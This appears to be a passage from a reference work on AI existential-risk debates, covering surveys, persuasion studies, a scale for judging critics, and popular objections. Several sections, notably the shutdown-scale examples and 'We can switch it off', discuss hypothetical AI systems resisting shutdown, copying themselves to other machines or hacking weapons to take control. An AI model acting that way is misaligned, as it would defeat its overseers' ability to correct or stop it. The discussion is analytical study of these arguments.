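### What happens when people hear the argument

To find out whether learning the theory changes minds, researchers can teach it to people and compare their answers before and after. Field tried this on a small scale, giving each respondent one of four short passages at random. The first was by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist whose cancer scenario Thorstad tried on GPT-4o, and it summarised the fear that AI will pursue the wrong objective. The second was an older warning by Bill Joy, mostly about technologies other than AI, and the third was Leopold Aschenbrenner's dramatic scenario of the near future. The fourth, included for comparison, was a magazine article about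 AI that did not mention extinction.

The respondents rated Russell's passage the most convincing, but none of the passages had a statistically significant effect on their beliefs. Field suggests that people may hold settled worldviews, or react defensively. But only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each passage, so the trial could reliably have detected only a large shift, of most of a point or more on the five-point scale. Less than five minutes of reading is also very little exposure, and of the four passages only Russell's sets out something close to the core theory. Some of the written complaints were not about the theory. One respondent objected that the passage's author had extrapolated "naively from a graph", which is a good reason to doubt a forecast but not the theory's premises.

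An hour of discussion may be enough to change some people's minds. In March 2026 Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, hosted a public event there on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, its co-author, spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who filled in the same survey before and after the event. Their mean estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 people who changed their estimate, 29 raised it.

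How much people moved depended on how much they had already heard or read about the argument.

| Earlier familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This is the best evidence that hearing the argument can change minds, but it has serious weaknesses. The audience was not typical, since they chose to spend an evening at a talk with that title and their mean estimate beforehand was already 50.5%. They were also told to assume that AI companies would go largely unimpeded, which probably raised their estimates. There was no comparison group, and people may feel some pressure to agree with a speaker they have just heard. The speaker also co-wrote the study. The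 drop among experts comes from two people out of ten, so it is very weak evidence.

The newcomers also became much more confident, by 0.8 of a point on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares take the general rise in confidence as a sign of greater clarity. But people could become more confident after an hour of listening mostly to one side's advocate, whether or not the advocate is right. A talk by Gallow or Thorstad might have moved the same newcomers the other way, but nobody has tested this.

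One result from the event counts against the idea that doubt comes from ignorance, at least in this audience. Before the talk, people who knew the argument well gave about the same estimates as people who hardly knew it. Afterwards, the newcomers were more worried than those who already knew it well.

Other people have heard the case and kept their objections. In 2022 Vael Gates interviewed about 100 AI experts, presented the standard arguments for existential risk and asked what they thought. Field later used an AI model to extract the main objections from 42 of the transcripts, and based the survey's statements on belief on them. People who had just heard the arguments thus commonly replied that AGI is too far away to worry about, that future AIs will be mere tools, and that people can always switch them off.

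The theory's premise about staying in operation directly answers the objection about the off switch, but someone who has heard the theory and still raises that objection may have found the answer unconvincing or may not have followed it. Gates also found that machine learning researchers preferred technical material by other machine learning researchers to anything philosophical. Some of them may therefore have been unconvinced because of how defenders presented the theory, rather than because of the theory itself.

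The longest exercise of this kind left the two sides almost as far apart as they began. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2024, describes how 22 people who disagreed sharply about the risk spent weeks studying and debating each other's arguments. The sceptics were mostly forecasters with strong records, and the concerned participants were specialists in the subject. At the end, the concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

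The institute had chosen these people because they disagreed, so they were probably harder to persuade than most. But after the sceptics had studied the argument for weeks, their estimate was still more than 150 times lower than that of the people they had been arguing with. Ignorance of the theory can't explain that gap, though it may well explain why some people dismiss the theory when they first hear it.

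### Why surveys of belief seem to contradict each other

Two large surveys seem to have found opposite views about extinction among AI researchers. The first is a series that AI Impacts has run since 2016. The median probability of extinction or a similarly bad outcome was at least 5% in its 2016, 2022 and 2023 waves. Grace and colleagues report that between 38% and 51% of respondents in 2023, depending on the question's wording, gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance. In September 2026 AI Impacts published its 2024 wave as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which sums up the respondents' expectations as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

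The other survey comes from University College London. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) collected 4,260 usable responses in the summer of 2024 from researchers who had posted AI papers online. They asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the 3,718 replies into categories by hand. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Existential risk got 3.4%. Karanam, a member of the team, titled a summary *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* and answered, "Our survey suggests not".

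Most of the apparent contradiction comes from the surveys asking different questions. If 100 researchers all put the chance of extinction at 5% and all worried most about criminals using AI, their median in the first survey would be 5%, and none of them would mention extinction in the second. Because the second survey asked for only one worry, researchers who didn't name extinction may still consider it a risk. Similarly, only 1.3% of the replies named harm to the environment, but this doesn't mean the other researchers think AI does no such harm.

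The categories also separate worries that the theory connects. Karanam lists "alignment and control" at 4.0% and "disempowerment" at 1.0%, apart from existential risk. Adding all three gives at most 8.4%, since one reply could count in up to three categories. But some of those replies are about ordinary failures of control, or about people losing a sense of purpose to automation. The share worried mainly about what the theory describes is therefore probably between 3% and 8%, a small minority about as large as the share whose main worry was jobs.

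Researchers' general optimism about AI doesn't settle the matter either, because someone can expect AI to turn out well and still see a small chance of it turning out terribly. In the London survey, 87% thought that the benefits of AI outweigh or balance the risks. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones if AI became better than humans at every task, but nearly half of those optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

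A critic could reasonably object that if researchers believed in a 5% chance of human extinction, far more of them would name it as their greatest worry, since few people would board a plane with those odds of crashing. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* offers the explanation that most machine learning researchers have no settled probability in mind. They will give a number on a survey, but it isn't a belief they use in their thinking. The survey answers give this some support, because they change a good deal with the wording of the question.

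In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, some respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similar outcome by any route, and their median was 5%. Others estimated the chance that this would happen because humans couldn't control AI, and their median was 10%. Losing control is only one of the routes, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so a real difference between the two groups is unlikely to explain the result. Mentioning a specific cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine.

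The researchers' answers about timing were even less consistent. Grace and colleagues asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when every occupation would be fully automatable. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. Some lag between the two is possible, but a lag of 69 years is implausible. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the well-documented weaknesses of expert surveys.

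Estimates also depend on how people are asked to give them. In a study by Karger and colleagues that AI Impacts describes, people saw examples of very unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their estimates as "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. AI Impacts replies that someone who meant 0.0001% and felt obliged to enter a whole number would have put 0 or 1, not 5. That is a fair point about rounding, but it doesn't show that 5% is a considered judgement. AI Impacts itself says that the forecasts are rough and that there is little reason to think them reliable.

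Each team also criticises the other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future, and point out that the group behind the question focuses on existential risk. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, complains that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

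AI Impacts replies that its invitation did not mention risk, and that about 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few can have quit because the questions annoyed them. Its response rate was also higher, at 15%. The London team reports a rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who opened the survey. The 4,260 responses it analysed were about 4% of the 99,516 invitations. Both surveys' rates are low enough that the people who replied may differ from those who did not, but that difference would have to be very large to explain the gap between the two results.

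Other surveys show that experts worry about AI, but not whether they accept the theory. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 out of 24 AI risks had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if nothing changed. But "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is a tenth of the damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise and far short of human extinction. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers in another survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. A researcher could favour that because of unemployment or cyberattacks, without believing that an AI would ever try to take control.

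One question in the AI Impacts surveys comes closer to testing the theory, because it presents an argument from Russell before asking respondents what they think of it. Russell argues that a system told to achieve one thing will often push everything left out of its instructions to an extreme, and that some of what was left out may matter a great deal to people. For example, a driverless car with the sole objective of arriving quickly would have no reason to avoid terrifying its passengers. In the 2023 survey, 41% of respondents called this a "very important" problem, according to *AI Impacts survey December 2023 edition*.

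Respondents could answer without knowing any terminology, so their answers are better evidence of what they think of the argument than answers to a question about instrumental convergence would be. But Russell's argument covers only the difficulty of giving a system the right goal, and Thorstad could accept all of it and still reject the theory. No survey has yet given researchers the reasoning for the later premises and asked where they stop agreeing.

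## How to test whether a critic has engaged with the theory

Without such a survey, readers have to judge a critic's understanding of the theory by what the critic has said or written. People tend to check criticism less carefully when they agree with it, so it helps to follow the same steps every time.

### Five checks and a scale

A reader can start by quoting the criticism, because an opponent's paraphrase often weakens it. The next step is to name the premise the criticism denies and check that the theory includes it. If it does, the reader can check whether the critic addresses the argument defenders give for that premise, and then whether the critic addresses the defenders' published reply to objections of that sort. For example, a critic who writes that computers can't hate anyone is denying that AI would be malicious. The theory doesn't include that premise, so the reader can stop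 there.

The scale below scores criticisms by how far they engage with the theory. It was created for this reference, and nobody has tested whether two readers would usually give the same criticism the same score. The examples are invented, and all concern an AI that might resist shutdown.

| Step | What the critic does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Attacks the speaker | Gives a reason to distrust the people who hold the theory, and denies no premise | "They only say this to attract investors." |
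| 2. Attacks a different theory | Denies something the theory doesn't include | "A computer can't hate us." |
| 3. Denies a premise | Denies something the theory does include, but ignores the argument for it | "An AI wouldn't care whether we turned it off." |
| 4. Addresses the argument | Explains why the argument for the premise fails | "Staying on would help with most goals, but that doesn't make it worth a fight." |
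| 5. Answers the reply | Explains why the defenders' answer fails too | "You say the fight would cost it almost nothing, but what counts as a cost depends on what it wants." |

The last example is a short version of Gallow's answer to Bostrom.

The scale measures engagement, so a critic at step 5 may still be mistaken, and a critic at step 1 may well be right that companies talk about extinction to attract investors. But a company's selfish motive is almost no evidence about whether a superintelligence would resist shutdown. Examples of step 1 are easy to find. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) suggests looking at each camp's language to "decode the motives" behind its declarations. That may help a reader decide whom to trust, but it doesn't address the theory's premises. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public weighs risks, mentions a *Washington Post* piece in which critics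 said the warnings "sound closer to a religion than research".

Some criticisms should get no score, because they aren't meant to show that the theory is false. A person could accept every premise and still say that talk of extinction takes attention away from other problems, which is a claim that needs its own evidence.

It would also be unfair to expect a critic to have found every reply on every forum, so step 5 should require an answer only to well-known replies that existed when the critic was writing, such as those in Bostrom or Carlsmith. A critic answering a reporter's question rarely has room to get past step 3.

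### Two older tests of understanding

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the Ideological Turing Test in a post on Econlib (2011). A person takes it by trying to pass for a believer in a view they reject, much as a computer in Alan Turing's original test tries to pass for a human. Another economist, Paul Krugman, had claimed that liberals could explain conservative views but conservatives could not explain liberal ones. Caplan, a libertarian, offered to join a chat room with five liberals who had doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was faking. Krugman would take the same test before libertarian readers. The judges have to hold the view being imitated, since an outsider might accept a caricature. Voters who guessed at random would pick the faker one time in six, so some would still pick out a perfect mimic.

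Researchers have since run written versions, which were fairly easy to pass. In Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, 902 Americans wrote at least 100 words on why they were a Democrat or a Republican, and half of them were lying. Another 746 people tried to spot the fakes and did no better than chance. In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) asked 600 people to give reasons for and against their own position on Brexit, Covid-19 vaccines or veganism. A reason for the opposing side passed if people who held that view agreed with it at least as strongly as they agreed, on average, with reasons written by their own side. Between 54% and 71% of these reasons passed, depending on the topic. People who said they often researched the topic were no more likely to pass.

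Passing the test therefore shows that someone knows what the other side says, and perhaps little more. A critic of AI risk could write "we might lose control of it", and every believer would agree, even if the critic had no idea why they expect that to happen. It would be much harder to pass an hour of questioning than to pass with a written paragraph.

People can also fail for reasons other than misunderstanding the view. Ilya Somin, a libertarian law professor, tried to argue like a liberal, and most of those who responded thought he had failed. In *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2011), he attributes this partly to readers knowing who he was and partly to his leaving out much of the aggressive rhetoric. A philosopher who knew the theory perfectly might likewise fail by not sounding like a LessWrong user. Brand and colleagues partly avoided this problem by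 deleting sarcastic remarks before anyone rated the reasons.

Taking the test may also change a critic's own views. In an experiment with 203 people, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) found that arguing the opposite side reduced participants' animosity and shifted their stance (*The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity*).

The other test is a set of rules from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's book *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013), reprinted in The Marginalian's *How to Criticize with Kindness* (2014). Dennett credits them to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, although LSE's *Rapoport’s Rules for critically handling literature and reviewing articles* (2017) describes them as Dennett's reconstruction from memory. A critic should first restate the target's position so well that the target wishes they had put it that way. The critic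 should then list any points of agreement, especially unusual ones, and mention anything they have learned from the target. The critic may object only after completing these steps.

A reader can check most of this in a published text, which is an advantage over Caplan's test. But the first rule lets the target decide whether the restatement is fair, and no one person speaks for this theory. Yudkowsky might reject a summary that Carlsmith would accept. Rapoport's own principles, in a 1960 book, were about getting two opponents to understand each other. Most criticism of AI risk is written for an audience instead, and a columnist with 800 words will usually leave out any thanks to the opponent.

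Politeness is also poor evidence of engagement, because a rude critic could find a real flaw and one who follows all four rules could still attack the wrong premise. Dennett didn't mean the rules to protect bad arguments. He says that if a generous attempt to find a defensible reading "comes up empty", it can do more damage than a hostile attack.

Neither test checks whether a critic has addressed the argument for a premise or the reply to an objection, so steps 4 and 5 are meant to check this. The steps are ordered similarly to Paul Graham's 2008 hierarchy of disagreement, which Brand and colleagues cite and which puts refuting the central point at the top.

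### "We can switch it off"

The fullest study of popular objections is *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk*, a November 2025 journal article by the philosopher Torben Swoboda, Risto Uuk and five colleagues. They rewrite three common arguments as numbered premises and test each one. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so the team isn't neutral. They say they weren't trying to capture any individual's exact view, so a particular critic's view may not have the flaws they find.

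One of their examples is from Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Asked in 2016 about a scenario in which AI wipes out humanity, he answered, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" He added that they would then turn the computers off. Schmidt denies one of the theory's premises, that people might fail to correct a dangerous system, but he ignores the defenders' reason for it, which is that a capable system would expect people to try to turn it off and would prepare for that. The remark belongs at step 3. By 2023 Schmidt was calling AI an existential risk, though mainly because of malicious use.

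Blake Richards and three co-authors gave a more developed version in 2023. They argued that a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity and computer chips, and so would have reason to keep them alive. This reaches step 4 because it applies the defenders' own reasoning about means and ends, counting people among the things the AI would need. They anticipated the obvious objection that a fully automated economy would end this dependence, and replied that such an economy is far off and that people would have many chances to reconsider before then.

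Swoboda and colleagues combine these remarks with Pinker's advice not to build a doomsday computer, and call the result the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. Before a superintelligence could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it runs on, automate the whole economy, let it have dangerous weapons, and fail to shut it down. People could prevent the catastrophe by stepping in at any of these points.

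The team finds the later checkpoints unconvincing. A superintelligence could copy itself to other machines or hack into weapons systems. It could also become so embedded in power grids and banks that shutting it down would cause widespread disruption. The team thinks the first checkpoint, the decision not to build it, is more promising. But people would have to recognise the danger in advance and agree to hold back, and no leading AI company joined the pause proposed in 2023.

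Their case against the later checkpoints relies heavily on defining a superintelligence as far better than people at almost everything. They infer from this that it would find a way round each obstacle. A critic would reach step 5 by answering that being cleverer than one's guards doesn't guarantee an escape, especially for a system that only runs on huge amounts of specialised hardware.

A bigger weakness of the Checkpoints Argument is that, even if it works, it shows only that people can prevent the catastrophe, which defenders of the theory already believe. The people who called for a pause were trying to use the first checkpoint. To refute the theory, a critic has to show that people would act in time.

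### "Why would it want to dominate?"

Swoboda and colleagues don't reconstruct this question as an argument, and its score depends on what the critic thinks the theory claims. A critic who means that machines have no urge to rule is at step 2, since the theory requires no such urge. A critic who knows that control is supposed to be a means to some other goal, and simply finds that hard to believe, is at step 3. Thorstad argues that an agent can find power useful without pursuing it, so he is at least at step 4. In conversation, the quickest way to find out what a critic means is to ask how they think a defender would answer.

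In a 2024 interview that Swoboda and colleagues quote, Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, gave a different reason for doubt, which was that she did not believe a superintelligent system "wouldn't care about our values". She was disputing a real premise of the theory, that an agent's intelligence doesn't determine its goals. But the quoted remark doesn't address Bostrom's argument that skill at reaching goals can serve almost any goal, so it is at step 3. In a 2022 paper, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that the premise about goals needs a narrower sense of "intelligence" than the claim that AI will surpass people does, so the two can't be combined in one argument. They are at step 4 because they object to the reasoning itself.

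### "The real danger is people"

Swoboda and colleagues call their second argument the Argument from Human Frailty. Its premise is that AI threatens humanity's existence only through human failings, such as carelessness, greed, poor foresight or malice. If so, people can reduce the danger by reducing those failings, which they have good reason to do anyway. Spending much on studying scenarios in which AI takes control would then be largely unnecessary.

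The team replies that the first premise is either doubtful or trivial. Several groups of researchers, each behaving sensibly, could make discoveries that are dangerous only in combination. If a defender of the argument counts their lack of coordination as a human failing too, then every accident with any technology comes from human failings, and the premise is no longer specific to AI. People might also need to study takeover scenarios to learn which failings matter most.

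The team accepts that reducing ordinary human failings would reduce many serious risks from AI. That is compatible with the theory, which includes the premise that people might fail to correct a dangerous system. The argument is about where to spend money, and in its usual form it contradicts none of the theory's premises. It should get no score unless the critic also claims that an AI could never take control by itself.

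### "It distracts from present harms"

The complaint about distraction is also compatible with the theory, since a real danger can draw attention away from other real dangers. According to Swoboda and colleagues, a 2023 *Nature* editorial made this complaint, arguing that talk of doomsday encourages nations to race to develop AI and lets a narrow group of technology executives dominate the discussion. *Big bang, low bar* responds by asking why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk. An individual can, but a regulator with a fixed number of staff has to choose, so the complaint needs evidence.

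The best experimental evidence is in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). The paper reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in content.

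The existential headlines increased people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they also distracted people from the immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. Those ratings changed as follows.

| What people rated | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
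| The likelihood of those harms (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| The impact they would have (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Five of the six changes go the opposite way from what the distraction hypothesis predicts, but only the +0.18 is statistically significant after correction for the large number of hypotheses. The drop of 0.42 is the one result that favours the critics. It just misses significance (adjusted P = 0.051) and did not recur in the third and largest experiment.

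This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't stop people worrying about bias or job losses, but much weaker evidence about the effect of years of such headlines. The participants also rated each risk separately, so they could give them all high scores, whereas budgets and parliamentary time are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding and regulatory attention.

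Swoboda and colleagues do consider institutions. In their version of the argument, talk of existential risk distracts from present harms by increasing hype and investment, giving technology executives more influence, shifting company statements towards the future, and directing laws at future AI. They find little evidence that the talk caused any of these effects. For example, investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022 to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply. California's governor signed laws against deepfakes and vetoed a bill about catastrophic risk. They also cite figures from the researcher Erich Grunewald, who found that interest in AI ethics, and funding for organisations working on it, had held steady or grown.

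Their conclusion that the complaint is "largely unsupported" seems right for the evidence they had, which mostly dates from 2023 and 2024. But some of that evidence is ambiguous. The vetoed bill shows the governor wasn't distracted, yet legislators had spent time passing it. The team also admits that the talk could cause some distraction in practice, and that admission would satisfy many critics.

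### How readers misuse the test

A reader can easily mistake vocabulary for understanding. Field's survey suggests that people can hold an idea without knowing its name, and they can also use the name without understanding the idea. For example, someone who writes that polite chatbots have refuted the orthogonality thesis has misunderstood it, because the thesis doesn't predict how any particular system will behave. Replacing each technical term with its definition helps show whether the sentence still makes sense.

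Another mistake is to score the weakest critic, or a good critic's weakest work. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2024 blog post by Thorstad as an example of the distraction argument. Anyone who read only that post might think Thorstad had nothing to say about the theory, but his paper on power-seeking examines it in detail. Caplan warned about this in his original proposal, where he wanted to compare intellectuals with intellectuals and entertainers with entertainers, preferably in the same field.

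Defenders can also change the version of the theory after each objection. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that "there is no standard argument to respond to". Their complaint has some basis, since *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* sets out ten separate cases. One is that AI will speed up the invention of other dangerous technologies. Refuting the core theory doesn't refute that case, but a defender who raises it in reply has changed the subject. Critics do something similar when they refute the claim that extinction is nearly certain and then dismiss Carlsmith's much lower estimate along with it. Both sides can avoid this by first agreeing on one text, such as Carlsmith's six premises.

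The most tempting mistake for a defender is to treat disagreement as proof of ignorance. A test that nobody can pass while rejecting the theory only measures agreement. A defender should be able to name at least one critic who understands the theory and thinks it is wrong, and Gallow and Thorstad are obvious candidates. It is also implausible that Bareis, Ackerl and Heil haven't read the literature, since they reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers to identify the unstated assumptions behind existential risk from AI. They describe the idea that AI could escape human control as highly contested. To check the test, it would be useful to have a believer and a doubter score the same passage separately and compare their results.

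### Defenders who misstate their critics

The same five steps apply to a defender answering a critic. A defender who says critics are ignorant or in denial is at step 1, and one who refutes something the critics never claimed is at step 2.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who takes existential risk very seriously, provides an example in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. He writes that Emma Hoes checked the common claim that existential risks "distract" from immediate harms, "and the claim simply is not true". But Hoes and Gilardi tested whether headlines change what the public worries about. The *Nature* editorial was about an arms race and who dominates the debate, and other critics complain about which laws politicians propose. A survey of the public can't refute those claims, so the passage is at step 2 as an answer to those critics.

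Some critics do talk as if the public were being distracted, and Mowshowitz's answer to them is a good one. The study's title also encourages his reading. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich news release, saying only that debating distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones. To address step 4, a defender would have to look at budgets, legislation and who gets invited to speak, as Swoboda and his colleagues began to do.

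## When a critic can reject the theory without studying it

The five steps are for judging people who have tried to answer the theory. Many people who doubt it have never tried, and that isn't always a fault, because nobody can study every theory that predicts a disaster. Most people rightly reject astrology without having read an astrologer. The question is whether a busy person may reject the theory of existential risk from AI in the same way.

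### The Courtier's Reply

When Richard Dawkins published *The God Delusion* in 2006, some reviewers complained that he knew too little theology. The biologist PZ Myers replied that December with a parody of "The Emperor's New Clothes". In it, a boy points out that the emperor is naked, and a courtier scolds him for not having read the learned works on the emperor's boots and feathered hat. A "Courtier's Reply" now means dismissing critics for not having read enough, without showing how the reading would answer them. Myers's objection is that the demand for more reading assumes the emperor has clothes, which is the point in dispute.

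A sceptic can say the same to anyone who tells them to read Bostrom. Defenders of the theory should take the point seriously, since one of their own accepted it when the subject was religion. Luke Muehlhauser, who later ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in 2010 that if no creator god exists, it doesn't matter which theologian best describes that god's grace.

*The Courtier's Reply* (2011), a blog post on atheists' use of that phrase, argues that a critic can ignore only what is irrelevant to their own reasons for rejecting a view. The theory of AI risk needs all its premises, so a sound objection to any one of them is enough to reject it. A critic with good independent grounds for thinking that no machine will ever outthink people doesn't need to read about what goals such a machine would have. But a critic who says that a really intelligent system would see that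 its goal was stupid is disputing the orthogonality thesis without having read the case for it.

The boy could see that the emperor was naked, but nobody can look at a superintelligence, so the AI sceptic needs an argument. Defenders of the theory can easily avoid acting like the courtiers if they state the argument that the critic has missed instead of naming a book. This usually takes two or three sentences.

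### The outside view

A critic can also set the theory's reasoning aside and take what forecasters call the outside view, judging a claim by how similar claims have fared. Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, does this in *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk that shares its title with Bostrom's book. He asks the audience to imagine people in robes at the door who say that a UFO will visit Earth in two years. After an hour, their case seems flawless. But they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and anyone with some experience of the world would recognise a cult. He sees similar warning signs in the belief in superintelligence, which offers a godlike being and several routes to immortality, and whose followers urgently need money.

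Besides making this comparison, Cegłowski's talk sets out six premises of Bostrom's argument and raises eleven objections. For example, he thinks complex minds probably have complex motives, so a machine that could discuss Shakespeare would be unlikely to care only about paperclips. He also says that people can't even build a secure webcam, so they will hardly manage to program a reliable morality into a machine that keeps redesigning itself. That objection helps the other side, because defenders of the theory fear the same failure. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) goes through his objections to the core idea in detail. A listener who remembers only the comparison has adopted Cegłowski's conclusion without his arguments for it.

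People still recommend the talk. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) quotes the talk's line that AI risk is "completely inaccessible to experiment", but leaves out the words that follow, "given our current technology". The full sentence was fair in 2016. Researchers now test AI agents for some of the behaviour the theory describes, although nobody can yet test a superintelligence.

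The main difficulty with the outside view is deciding which claims count as similar. Cegłowski's talk opens with physicists in 1945 asking whether the first atomic bomb test might set the atmosphere on fire by starting a self-sustaining fusion reaction in nitrogen. He calls this "a legitimate concern", although, like AI risk, it was a fear that a new invention might end the world. The physicists analyzed the risk and found a satisfactory margin of safety. Critics who group AI risk with the bomb rather than with UFO cults will want a similar analysis instead of ignoring the risk.

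Cegłowski separates the two cases because physicists understood nuclear reactions fairly well, whereas he compares our understanding of the mind to alchemy. But if he is right, nobody can do the reassuring calculation for AI either. Ignorance on that scale is a reason to distrust confident predictions of safety as well as disaster. A critic who takes the outside view can group AI with different sets of cases and see whether the answer changes. Here it changes a great deal, so the outside view doesn't settle much.

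A simpler version of the objection, without the comparison to cults, is that people have predicted the end of the world many times and have always been wrong. Defenders reply that nobody would survive extinction to record a correct prediction, so anyone who checks will find only failures, however great the dangers were. Cegłowski tells his audience that the physicists must have been right, since everyone is there at the conference. He is correct, but if the physicists had been wrong, there would have been no audience to tell.

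This reply is good up to a point. Suppose that humanity had faced 50 separate dangers, each with a real 10% chance of killing everyone. The chance of surviving them all would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so it seems more likely that most of the dangers were smaller than people said. Philosophers disagree about whether survivors may reason like this, since survivors would see no extinction in their past however large the dangers were. But many failed prophecies don't raise this problem. If someone predicts that a UFO will land in two years and none does, they were wrong, whatever the UFO would have done next. People can also check warnings of lesser disasters, such as pandemics and financial crashes, and some of those warnings came true. The record justifies assigning a low initial probability to prophecies in general, but it is a poor guide to a danger with a new cause.

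### Arguments too clever to trust

Some people hear the theory, can't find a flaw in it, and still don't believe it. The best defence of this response comes from Scott Alexander, who is on the other side of the AI dispute. Cegłowski cites his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013) in the talk. As a young man, Alexander read Immanuel Velikovsky, who proposed a radical revision of ancient history, and found him obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals and found those obviously correct, and then the rebuttals of the rebuttals. He escaped this cycle by reading other crackpots, who seemed to prove their theories just as well but contradicted each other. One traced the story of Noah's Flood to the loss of Atlantis, and another to a shift in the planet's orbit. He decided that he was gullible about ancient history and should believe the professors.

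Alexander also explains the idea in terms of probability. If false arguments in some field sound as convincing to a person as true ones, being convinced is no evidence for the conclusion. Suppose someone gives a theory a 1% chance, and true theories of this kind convince them 90% of the time. If false ones do too, the person should stay at 1%. If false ones convince them only 30% of the time, being convinced triples the odds, so their estimate should rise to about 3%. On this reasoning, the newcomers at the Harvard event, who raised their estimates by an average of 12 points after an hour, may have moved too far.

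But the same reasoning applies to arguments against the theory. People who can't tell good arguments about AI from bad ones shouldn't trust an elegant refutation either. Cegłowski's talk is at least as entertaining as most of the work he criticizes. They have to rely on what they already believed and on the opinions of people who can judge the arguments. Alexander applies the idea only to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He is glad that some people don't have this defence, since only they can find out that something everyone takes for granted is wrong.

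Deferring to experts gives a different result for AI than for Velikovsky, whom almost all historians reject. Hinton takes the danger seriously, and in the 2023 AI Impacts survey the median researcher put the chance of extinction or a similar outcome at 5%. An outsider should therefore start with a much higher estimate for AI risk than for a UFO cult's claims. How much higher is harder to say, because the experts disagree and being good at building AI doesn't make someone good at predicting its effects on the world. Still, someone who defers to historians about ancient history needs a reason to ignore AI researchers about AI.

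### Evidence the critic knows about but hasn't read

A critic may also know that serious people have defended the theory at length, but not have read any of those defences. Philosophers call evidence that someone knows exists but hasn't seen "unpossessed evidence". *Knowing Our Limits* (Fantl, 2020), a review of Nathan Ballantyne's 2019 book of the same name, summarises Ballantyne's argument that controversial questions usually have plenty of evidence on both sides. Non-experts probably couldn't answer all the opposing evidence they haven't seen, he argues, and should be less confident once they realise this.

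Ballantyne allows an exception when someone has a specific reason to distrust the unseen evidence, as with nicotine research that tobacco companies paid for. He also warns against "epistemic trespassing", which means taking a position in a field without its evidence or the skill to interpret it. A philosopher writing about machine learning may be trespassing, and so may a machine learning researcher writing about what a rational agent would want.

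Taken too far, the argument would leave people unsure of almost everything. Milburn, in *Unpossessed evidence*, points out that a philosopher who has read hardly any medical research can still be confident that heavy smoking is linked to lung disease. Milburn's test is whether "respectable inquirers", meaning people with a reasonable chance of interpreting their evidence correctly, think the unread evidence counts against a belief. In his example, a 16-year-old reads the psychologist B. F. Skinner, becomes a convinced behaviourist, and then hears that Noam Chomsky has attacked Skinner's view. Even before reading Chomsky, she can no longer take behaviourism for granted. But people can dismiss a Victorian treatise on the flat Earth without reading it.

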